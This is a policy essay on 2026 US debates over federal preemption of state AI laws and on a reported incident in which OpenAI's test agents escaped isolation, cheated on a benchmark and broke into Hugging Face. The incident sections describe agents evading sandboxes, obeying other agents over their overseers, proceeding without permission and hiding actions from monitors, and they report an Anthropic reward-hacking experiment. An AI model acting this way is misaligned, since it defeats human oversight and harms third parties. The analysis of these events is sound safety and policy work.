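A bill in Utah combined the two causes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed that large developers publish a public safety plan and, for popular chatbots that children could foreseeably use, a child-protection plan. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which went no further. This suggests that concern about visible harms does not always protect catastrophic-risk rules from political opposition, even within the sponsor's own party.

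The child-protection plan did not save the safety plan, and may have failed because the two were paired. We can't tell from one bill which part the White House disliked, though its separate hostility to the RAISE Act hints that it was the safety plan. The bill did not hurt Fiefia politically, and in June he won 69.5% of the vote against a sitting state senator in a Republican primary.

He has since moved towards dividing the subjects between the states and the federal government. At a panel in December 2026, he said that states should keep control of matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He still opposes broad preemption and plans to reintroduce his bill.

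### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had by then released a similar proposal with four other members of the House. Their 269-page draft came out on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan had already drawn significant criticism over the idea of preemption.

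The draft offered catastrophic-risk groups a lot. The largest developers would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, every six months, pay a federally licensed auditor to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Developers would have had 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Fines could have reached $1 million a day for each violation. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, the draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body.

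In return, states would have lost, for three years, the power to regulate the development of AI models. They could still have regulated what companies did with a model after releasing it. One of the draft's backers, Erin Houchin, said this preserved states' ability to protect children.

The draft would have overridden California's SB 53, which is about how developers build and test models. Most of California's SB 243 would probably have survived, because most of it concerns how a company runs a chatbot service. But the line between developing a model and running a service is hard to draw. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, a chatbot law might require a company to change how it trains or tests a model before release, and a court could treat that as regulating development.

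This was a better offer than the 2025 compromise, which would have blocked state laws on catastrophic risk and replaced them with nothing. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who works on severe risks from AI, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the new proposal was in some respects stronger than the state laws it would have replaced. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, but developers choose and pay their auditors, and the state has little capacity to set detailed standards for them. Auditors may then compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, write rules on conflicts of interest and remove the licences of bad ones. He sees a similar weakness in California, where xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory, general plan and the state can't realistically make it say more.

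Bullock nevertheless concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written, because its wording on development might override many laws besides the three on catastrophic risk. He would have accepted federal rules on catastrophic risk that replaced only state rules on catastrophic risk.

#### Why child-safety groups had little to gain

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) limits "catastrophic risk" to mass harm that arises when a model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves would not normally qualify, however many it reached. The main federal duties therefore give child-safety groups almost nothing, and the preemption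 clause puts some of their future laws at risk.

They had a good reason to object, and many others objected too. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, said that restricting states in this way was unacceptable. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that technology companies would use the clause in court against state protections. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the bill traded away child-safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return".

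The more surprising opponents were groups concerned with catastrophic risk, since the bill addressed that risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Leicht calls the premier safety advocacy group, used some of the most visible harms in its advertisements against Trahan. By Leicht's account, the advertisements focused on preemption, which the group linked to murders and school shootings, and left out what the draft would do for safety. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

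Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and he doubts it would have passed anyway. He worries more that the next politician who considers a difficult compromise on AI safety will remember the advertisements. He thinks the 2025 alliance is very good at blocking proposals but can't easily be redirected to support one, because most of its members would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk alone. If he is right, safety groups gained their allies' help in 2025 but lost some freedom to make a deal in 2026.

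Bullock is more hopeful, expecting child-safety advocates to support a strictly one-to-one exchange, or at least stay neutral, if it clearly left their laws alone. Leicht's account implies that these groups oppose preemption almost on principle, whereas Bullock's implies that they are protecting their own laws. The events of June 2025 fit Bullock's account better, since Blackburn was willing to accept preemption of other people's laws. But she was one senator, and campaign groups may be less flexible.

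#### A better offer, with fewer backers

Leicht believes the safety groups said no because they expected public concern about AI to grow, and any deal to improve if they waited. So far, the text has improved from their point of view.

On 23 July 2026 the draft's six backers introduced its catastrophic-risk provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law this clause targets. The bill expressly keeps state laws protecting minors. This is very close to the exchange Bullock had asked for.

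The bill also dealt with one of his complaints, that the draft didn't make clear what would happen if auditors found a developer's safeguards inadequate. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development or use. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to act before a catastrophe was imminent.

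On 19 November Trahan went further by proposing "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. The table shows how the terms have changed.

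| Proposal | State child-safety laws | State catastrophic-risk laws | Federal catastrophic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Exempt unless too burdensome | Blocked for five years | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Left out of proposed preemption | Not exempt | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Mostly kept | Blocked for three years | Audits, plans, incident reports |
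| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Kept | New duties barred | The same, plus emergency orders |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Kept | Stricter laws kept | More reporting and audits |

The waiting strategy doesn't account for all of the bill's improvements. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month the FRONTIER Act appeared, and in November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Either event could have strengthened the bill regardless of what the safety groups had said in June. Some changes came from ordinary consultation, since Trahan's office had signalled early that it might fix several faults.

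A better text does not necessarily make the bill more likely to become law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December. By 1 December he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and at least 259 in the House, where overriding a presidential veto takes 290 if everyone votes. The bill therefore still needs Republican support, but the floor removes much of what Obernolte wanted from it.

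Work on visible harms could also take up the time of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received the FRONTIER Act and also writes consumer protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum counts five major federal chatbot proposals, which could compete with the Act for hearings. Such a delay is plausible, but nobody has shown that a chatbot bill caused one. Other parts of the June draft, on research and education, had already cleared a different committee in July, but this mostly shows that committees work at different speeds.

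### A broad movement or a narrow one?

People who favour a broad movement argue that catastrophic-risk groups have little power on their own. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that the cause can never match the industry's money unless it joins with groups that have voters behind them. He says Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and whoever is organised will shape the result. He also says a protest about jobs, surveillance, children or data centres might draw a crowd, while one about extinction won't.

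McCoy also thinks the causes belong together, because he sees all these harms as symptoms of unaccountable companies. John Sherman of the AI Risk Network is more tactical. His main concern is extinction, but he thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to raise the issue, through parents' worries about their children and neighbours' worries about data centres.

Kasirzadeh argues that legislators can write rules for failures they can observe without deciding whether superintelligence is possible, and that talk of extinction may strike practical politicians as science fiction. Yet California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on catastrophic risk. They avoided the question of superintelligence by defining a catastrophe in deaths, injuries and dollars. Lawmakers will evidently vote for such rules even when the bill doesn't also respond to a chatbot scandal.

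Leicht is the best-known opponent of a mass movement. He fears that if AI safety advocates take on everyone's concerns, they will drop existential risk when it comes time to write a law. Child-safety bills and bans on new data centres rally people but don't necessarily make good policy on catastrophic risk. He would rather rely on expert credibility and most people's existing mild support for regulating AI, and he thinks a clumsy popular campaign could damage both. McCoy calls this attitude "anti-politics". Leicht concedes that experts who work out of public view lose touch with everyone else.

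The executive order supports Leicht's fear that politicians will drop catastrophic risk, because it protected child-safety laws but not catastrophic-risk laws. Still, a narrower movement would not necessarily have done better. The White House would hardly have treated SB 53 more favorably if safety groups had ignored children, and without child-safety groups the alliance might have lost in July 2025.

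#### What voters say

Polls consistently find that Americans want more regulation of AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), 65% said the government had done too little, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. That question combined worries about software with worries about large buildings and their electricity use, so the result can't show which harm influenced voters.

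Existential risk does badly when pollsters ask people to rank their concerns, and in a 2025 Seismic poll it came last in every demographic group. That evidence favors Sherman's indirect approach, but people can rank a risk last and still want a law about it. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project polled the two sponsors' districts. Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in Obernolte's district opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic AI risk. The pollster was campaigning against the draft, so the exact figure should be treated with caution.

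None of these polls tests the coalition claim, because none measures whether people who join a campaign over chatbots and children later become more willing to support rules on biological weapons or loss of control. A campaign group could test this by asking new members about both subjects when they join and again a year later, and comparing their answers with those of similar people who never joined.

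### When an ally becomes a bargaining chip

Suppose that 45 of 100 senators want to override all state AI laws, 40 oppose any override, and 15 will accept one as long as state child-safety laws survive. A bill needs 60 votes. One that overrides all state AI laws gets 45 and fails, so catastrophic-risk groups benefit from having child-safety groups as allies. If the sponsors then add a reliable exemption for child safety, the 15 switch sides and the bill passes, overriding state laws on catastrophic risk.

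In June 2025 the exemption was unreliable, so the equivalent of those 15 came back. Such allies are useful against a broad attack, but a properly drafted exemption can win them away, and the FRONTIER Act largely had one a year later. Catastrophic-risk groups could prevent this by persuading even one of the 15 to care about catastrophic-risk laws too. A broad movement would be very valuable if it regularly won such support, but Blackburn's first decision in 2025 is a reminder that working on the same side doesn't automatically produce it.

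Passing a law is harder than blocking one because allies need a reason to support it. The FRONTIER Act leaves child-safety groups' laws alone but gives the groups nothing new, so its sponsors may get no more than neutrality from them. Fiefia's bill offered something on both child safety and catastrophic risk, but the White House opposed the whole bill.

Trahan's floor would largely end this kind of bargaining, since sponsors can't trade away stricter state laws that federal law leaves in force. It would also leave companies with much of the variation in state rules that they have been trying to escape. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the December panel that the industry wants one national approach. A floor doesn't provide that, so Trahan may have little to offer the Republicans whose votes she needs.

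## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and what followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. Defenders of accident-focused work argue that visible failures like this one win support for measures against catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic published dated accounts of what they stopped and whom they moved in the months that followed, which give some evidence on whether this is true.

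### The attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline, but hundreds of agents found ways to message each other and get online, where they looked for the answers. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

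From 10 July the agents used what they found online to get into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Most had already got the right answers by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the test also checked how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, and the next day the company worked out that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier chances to stop them. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, agents knocked out an internal service, and staff repaired it and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been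 doing.

On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Most of what the public knows about the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI.

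### Security failure or early loss of control?

OpenAI (2026) filed its first announcement, on 21 July, under "Security" and called the event a security incident. Five weeks later it called the event a "warning shot" for loss of control. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

Plenty of evidence supports the security reading. OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards it uses for customers. It also had not switched on its system for monitoring models' written reasoning. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, a model could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

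Joshua Saxe, who used to lead technical work on AI security at Meta, told ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew this could happen and had not taken basic measures to prevent it. Security specialists quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focused on weak monitoring and governance, and on OpenAI's failure to act on suspicious behaviour.

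The incident can be read as a loss of control because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some noted in their reasoning that they probably had no permission, then carried on. One hesitated, then treated another agent's message to go ahead as authorisation. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators for METR and Redwood, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra* that this might be the clearest warning people ever get.

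The Hugging Face incident was not a loss of control under the definition Bengio and colleagues use, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it noticed them. But it was closer to one than the PocketOS deletion, because these agents worked around restrictions for days and helped one another do it. The attack did little harm to the public but involved abilities that a much worse event would also need, which makes it similar to a leak at Texas City that hurt nobody.

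The two readings are compatible. Ordinary access controls would have stopped these agents, and the agents were also trying to get unauthorized access. People disagree mainly about which of these facts will matter more as models improve. The monitoring that OpenAI says would have caught the attack depends on agents writing down incriminating plans, which GPT-6 Astra is already less likely to do than its predecessor.

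#### A small fault that grows

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that an everyday fault can lead to behaviour like that of the agents. Models sometimes cheat on their training tasks, for example by tricking the program that marks their work. This is called reward hacking. A customer might see it when a coding assistant makes a test pass without fixing the bug.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that made cheating possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. To satisfy an automated marker, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several models already on sale.

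If this result holds up, work on cheating has a high carry-over (s in the earlier formula), even when a company does it because customers complain. The result is good evidence for Casper's view that near-term problems can teach people about later ones. But it is one experiment, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its own precautions worked. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

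### Where each reading would send money and staff

Someone who sees the incident as a security failure would spend additional money on isolating test systems, monitoring agents and making sure that staff act on alarms. Much of this is ordinary security engineering, and companies can hire people from outside AI to do it. Someone who sees the incident as an alignment problem would instead fund research on how models learn to cheat, cooperate without permission and ignore limits. That research needs people who know how to train large models, and they are scarcer.

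Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter sceptical of claims about superintelligence, try to combine the readings in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They distinguish alignment, which changes the model, from control, which puts limits and monitoring around it. They think known control methods would have prevented the attack, but that agents will outgrow those methods unless companies pay for better ones. They want funding for research on control, for turning existing research into tools that engineers can use, and for changes in how companies are run so that staff use those tools. In their view, extra money for control would do more good than extra money for alignment.

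They also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to accidents during model development.

This makes it harder to separate work on accidents from work on catastrophic risk. Better isolation and narrower access keys help against both careless and hostile agents. But a year without an escape could give false assurance if no agent had seriously tried to escape.

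OpenAI both added isolation and monitoring and trained models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. A job that needs 1,000 chips to run its models would therefore need roughly 200 more. This 20% is separate from the 20% in OpenAI's 2023 pledge, and it adds to the computing power needed for the research that OpenAI wants to monitor.

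### Who gave up time and staff

Several of the changes involved reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned it a reward. The tasks and the software around them are called training environments. These were the main steps in 2026:

| When | Step | What lost time or staff |
|---|---|---|
| April to early summer | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Products |
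| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Capability research |
| July and August | OpenAI stopped many research jobs and paused some training for two weeks | Mostly capability research |
| August | Anthropic paused cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Catastrophic-risk testing and capability research |
| September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | Capability research |

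#### Anthropic's engineers

Anthropic's transfer of product engineers is the clearest case of a company moving people to this kind of work, but the July incidents did not cause it. Anthropic's own post says the effort began in early April, because its models had become attractive to thieves and its use of agents had outgrown its defences. Most teams had returned to their usual work by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* nevertheless described the transfer as a response to the incidents.

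The engineers came from Anthropic's product teams, which stopped building most new features in the meantime. Some researchers also moved from training new models to safeguards and security. Glass.ai had estimated that Anthropic had 119 safety staff, so the company may have moved more people into this work for a few months than it had safety specialists.

If none of the 150 came from catastrophic-risk work, the displacement rate, d, was zero. Even at a carry-over of 0.15, they would have contributed as much as about 22 dedicated staff while they were there. Anthropic says the effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. It doesn't say whether alignment researchers lost any time, so d may have been slightly above zero.

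The April work also had a large gap, because it concentrated on Anthropic's own systems and left out evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July happened during tests in an outside company's environment. Even a lot of hardening in the wrong place can therefore do little about a particular danger.

#### The training pauses

Anthropic had given up some progress on new models before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of cheating. By spring its staff were producing training environments faster than they could check them. During the April freeze they found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and put the faulty ones back only after fixing them.

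After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also paused cyber evaluations by outside partners and, briefly, its own. Those evaluations measure whether a model could carry out serious attacks, so an accident did interrupt work on catastrophic risk, though only for a short time and to make the tests safer.

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. Some safety research needs those systems too. OpenAI said on 18 August that it was moving safety and alignment jobs to more secure systems first, so they should have been delayed less than capability research.

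It also announced that day that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It later said that it had moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but not how many or from which teams. The Preparedness team's disputed reorganisation happened in the same weeks, so the number of people working on catastrophic risk could have gone up or down.

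The attack was only part of the reason for the pause. Forlini reported that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had also found that its unreleased Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, and its own rules committed it to pausing at that level. OpenAI had written those rules years earlier as part of its work on catastrophic risk. It is hard to say whether an embarrassing accident alone would have led to the pause, or whether OpenAI would have followed its rules as readily without the accident.

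Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause as a sign that a company could take the time needed to meet a safety standard. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that market pressure would affect how long any company continued to do so.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had teams of agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood reported that month that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds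 of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

Capability research and products lost much more from the incident and its aftermath than catastrophic-risk work did, the opposite of what the displacement argument predicts. But a break-in by hundreds of agents is an unusual accident, and a more ordinary one, such as a chatbot inventing a discount fare, would not stop a training run.

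### The official inquiries

By 10 August, members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. A month later, senators from both parties separately sent OpenAI questions about the attack. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) linked the questions to growing concern in Washington that AI could escape human control.

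Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley treated the attack as a matter of product liability. He wanted a company that makes a faulty AI system to pay for the harm, like any other manufacturer. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about models' abilities, safeguards and incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

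The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry who said it would probably cover harm from rogue AI systems. The same person said the inquiry's first steps came before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack may have affected its direction or speed but could not have prompted it.

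Both Hawley's proposal and the FTC's inquiry apply ordinary product rules to something that people worried about catastrophe also fear. This saves lawmakers time, because they can ask who should pay for a break-in without a new theory of AI. Liability is a weaker protection against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay for damage worth more than it owns. Insurance may not cover the rest. In a follow-up essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, excludes severe state-backed cyberattacks because the losses could exceed what insurers can absorb.

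There is no evidence of what the senators or the FTC's staff would otherwise have done with the time. The FTC's inquiry could even draw effort away from everyday harms, if investigators who might have looked into chatbots and personal data spend their time on escaped agents.

### The quarrel with cybersecurity specialists

AI safety researchers and cybersecurity specialists argued about the attack, and by October their dispute was prominent enough for Time to cover. Booth (2026), in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, describes a disagreement over how to keep AI under control and who should decide whether it is safe.

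Part of the debate was about who gets to advise politicians. On 16 September Bernie Sanders invited Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Cotra to brief senators on extreme dangers from AI. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, complained that nobody there represented cybersecurity, forensics or incident response, the fields that deal with break-ins. He also doubted that people who quote high odds of extinction fully believe them, since they don't seem to be cashing in their retirement savings. That is a poor test, because someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster will probably still need those savings. His complaint about the guest list is more serious, because a senator who heard only from these speakers might have learned why agents are dangerous but not how a company should contain one.

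Cybersecurity specialists have little commercial reason to study catastrophe. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, a consultant describes trying to sell advice on AI security. The clients' spending was a small example of the separate-budgets argument: they had little interest in very capable future systems but would pay for help with data privacy, legal compliance and reputation. The consultant found that these were often forms of the same problem, and used them to start the conversation.

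Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety researchers rely too much on alignment and that security specialists wrongly treat control as a solved problem. They also say that cybersecurity has no tradition of studying disasters that spread through many systems at once. Years ago, Narayanan told his students that a cascade of failures could shut down most of the internet. He says he had to do original research for the class because his field had paid the subject so little attention. So a profession can be very good at handling everyday attacks and still neglect rare ones.

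Security specialists also criticize AI safety groups' priorities. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, written before the attack, says that these groups mostly use "AI security" to mean stopping China from stealing American models. Its author, a cybersecurity professional, supports protecting models from theft but objects that this usage changes what people are trying to protect. Preventing theft does not protect a hospital whose own AI system is easy to manipulate.

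Breakthrough Journal goes further, arguing that talk of extinction has taken time and attention from the ways people could misuse AI, including misuse that causes catastrophes short of extinction. It offers no figures for this, and the claim that everyday accidents distract from catastrophe also lacks them.

### Did the attack win public attention?

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning that the company was being careless with a technology that could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor say the agent attacks drew "orders of magnitude" less media attention and public awareness than his resignation did. If so, a real accident did far less than one person's warning to make the public notice AI risk, which is a problem for anyone who relies on visible failures to win allies.

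They offer plausible reasons. Hacks are in the news every day, and this one did no known harm to ordinary people. Extinction is frightening and easy to understand. People in AI safety were also eager to talk to journalists once there was a story about a person.

However, they give no counts of articles, broadcasts or searches, and "orders of magnitude" would mean at least a hundredfold difference. Other writers agree about the direction. IT Brew's *AI threats and risk are changing how we see the technology* says fear of extinction took over public discussion after Coxon resigned, and Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers* says the subject spread further than even experienced commentators would have predicted. But these are impressions from people who follow AI closely.

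Narayanan and Kapoor's essay cites a Gallup poll in which about half a percent of people name AI or advancing computer technology as the most important problem. That is a reason for caution about how deep any of this attention went, but without figures from before and after each event, it can't show which had more effect. Someone could check the comparison by counting stories in the same newspapers for two weeks after 21 July and two weeks after 8 September, though the second count would include stories that mentioned the attack because of the resignation.

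The two events are also hard to separate because the attack may have helped produce the reaction to Coxon, while getting little coverage itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think the muted reaction to the attacks had left safety researchers anxious and ready to speak out. *Interconnects* also describes an audience ready to react. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, published two days after Coxon resigned, says people had already begun to admit they thought AI might kill everyone.

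*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Hawley cited recent warnings about extinction to strengthen his inquiry into the break-in. The warnings made the inquiry seem urgent, and the break-in gave him a specific event to ask about, which may have been easier to investigate than a prediction.

The people who changed most before Coxon resigned were already close to the problem. By then, OpenAI had paused training, Anthropic had stopped its evaluations, and some members of Congress were working on the kill-switch bill. A visible failure can evidently change what companies do even if it hasn't become a popular cause.

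### Is attention zero-sum?

The best experiments on competition for attention test the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, then asked what worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

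Events in 2023 mostly support the same conclusion. Extinction risk became a major public subject that spring, when well-known researchers signed open letters about it. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million, more than double its previous grant. President Biden's executive order in October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as more extreme dangers. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November covered subjects related to existential risk.

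Google searches show a weak, mixed pattern. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about AI and copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. For most other subjects, the effect was too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Something else, such as the release of a new chatbot, could have changed searches for several of these subjects at once.

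These results are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. They are much weaker evidence that stories about accidents leave concern about catastrophe unchanged. Someone who reads about extinction may still believe that hiring software is biased, because the risk of extinction is no reason to doubt it. But someone who reads that a chatbot invented a discount fare may conclude that AI is too stupid to be dangerous. The Hugging Face attack probably has the opposite effect, because the agents were good at something harmful.

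Survey respondents can also say they worry about every risk at once, whereas a front page has limited room and Sanders's briefing had a limited number of speakers. Researchers could test displacement more directly by showing people reports of everyday AI failures and then asking how much public money should go to preventing a loss of control. One version of the reports should say that the company has fixed the fault. Reading about a failure might increase support for that spending, but reading about a successful repair might reduce it by making people think the company had the larger danger under control too.
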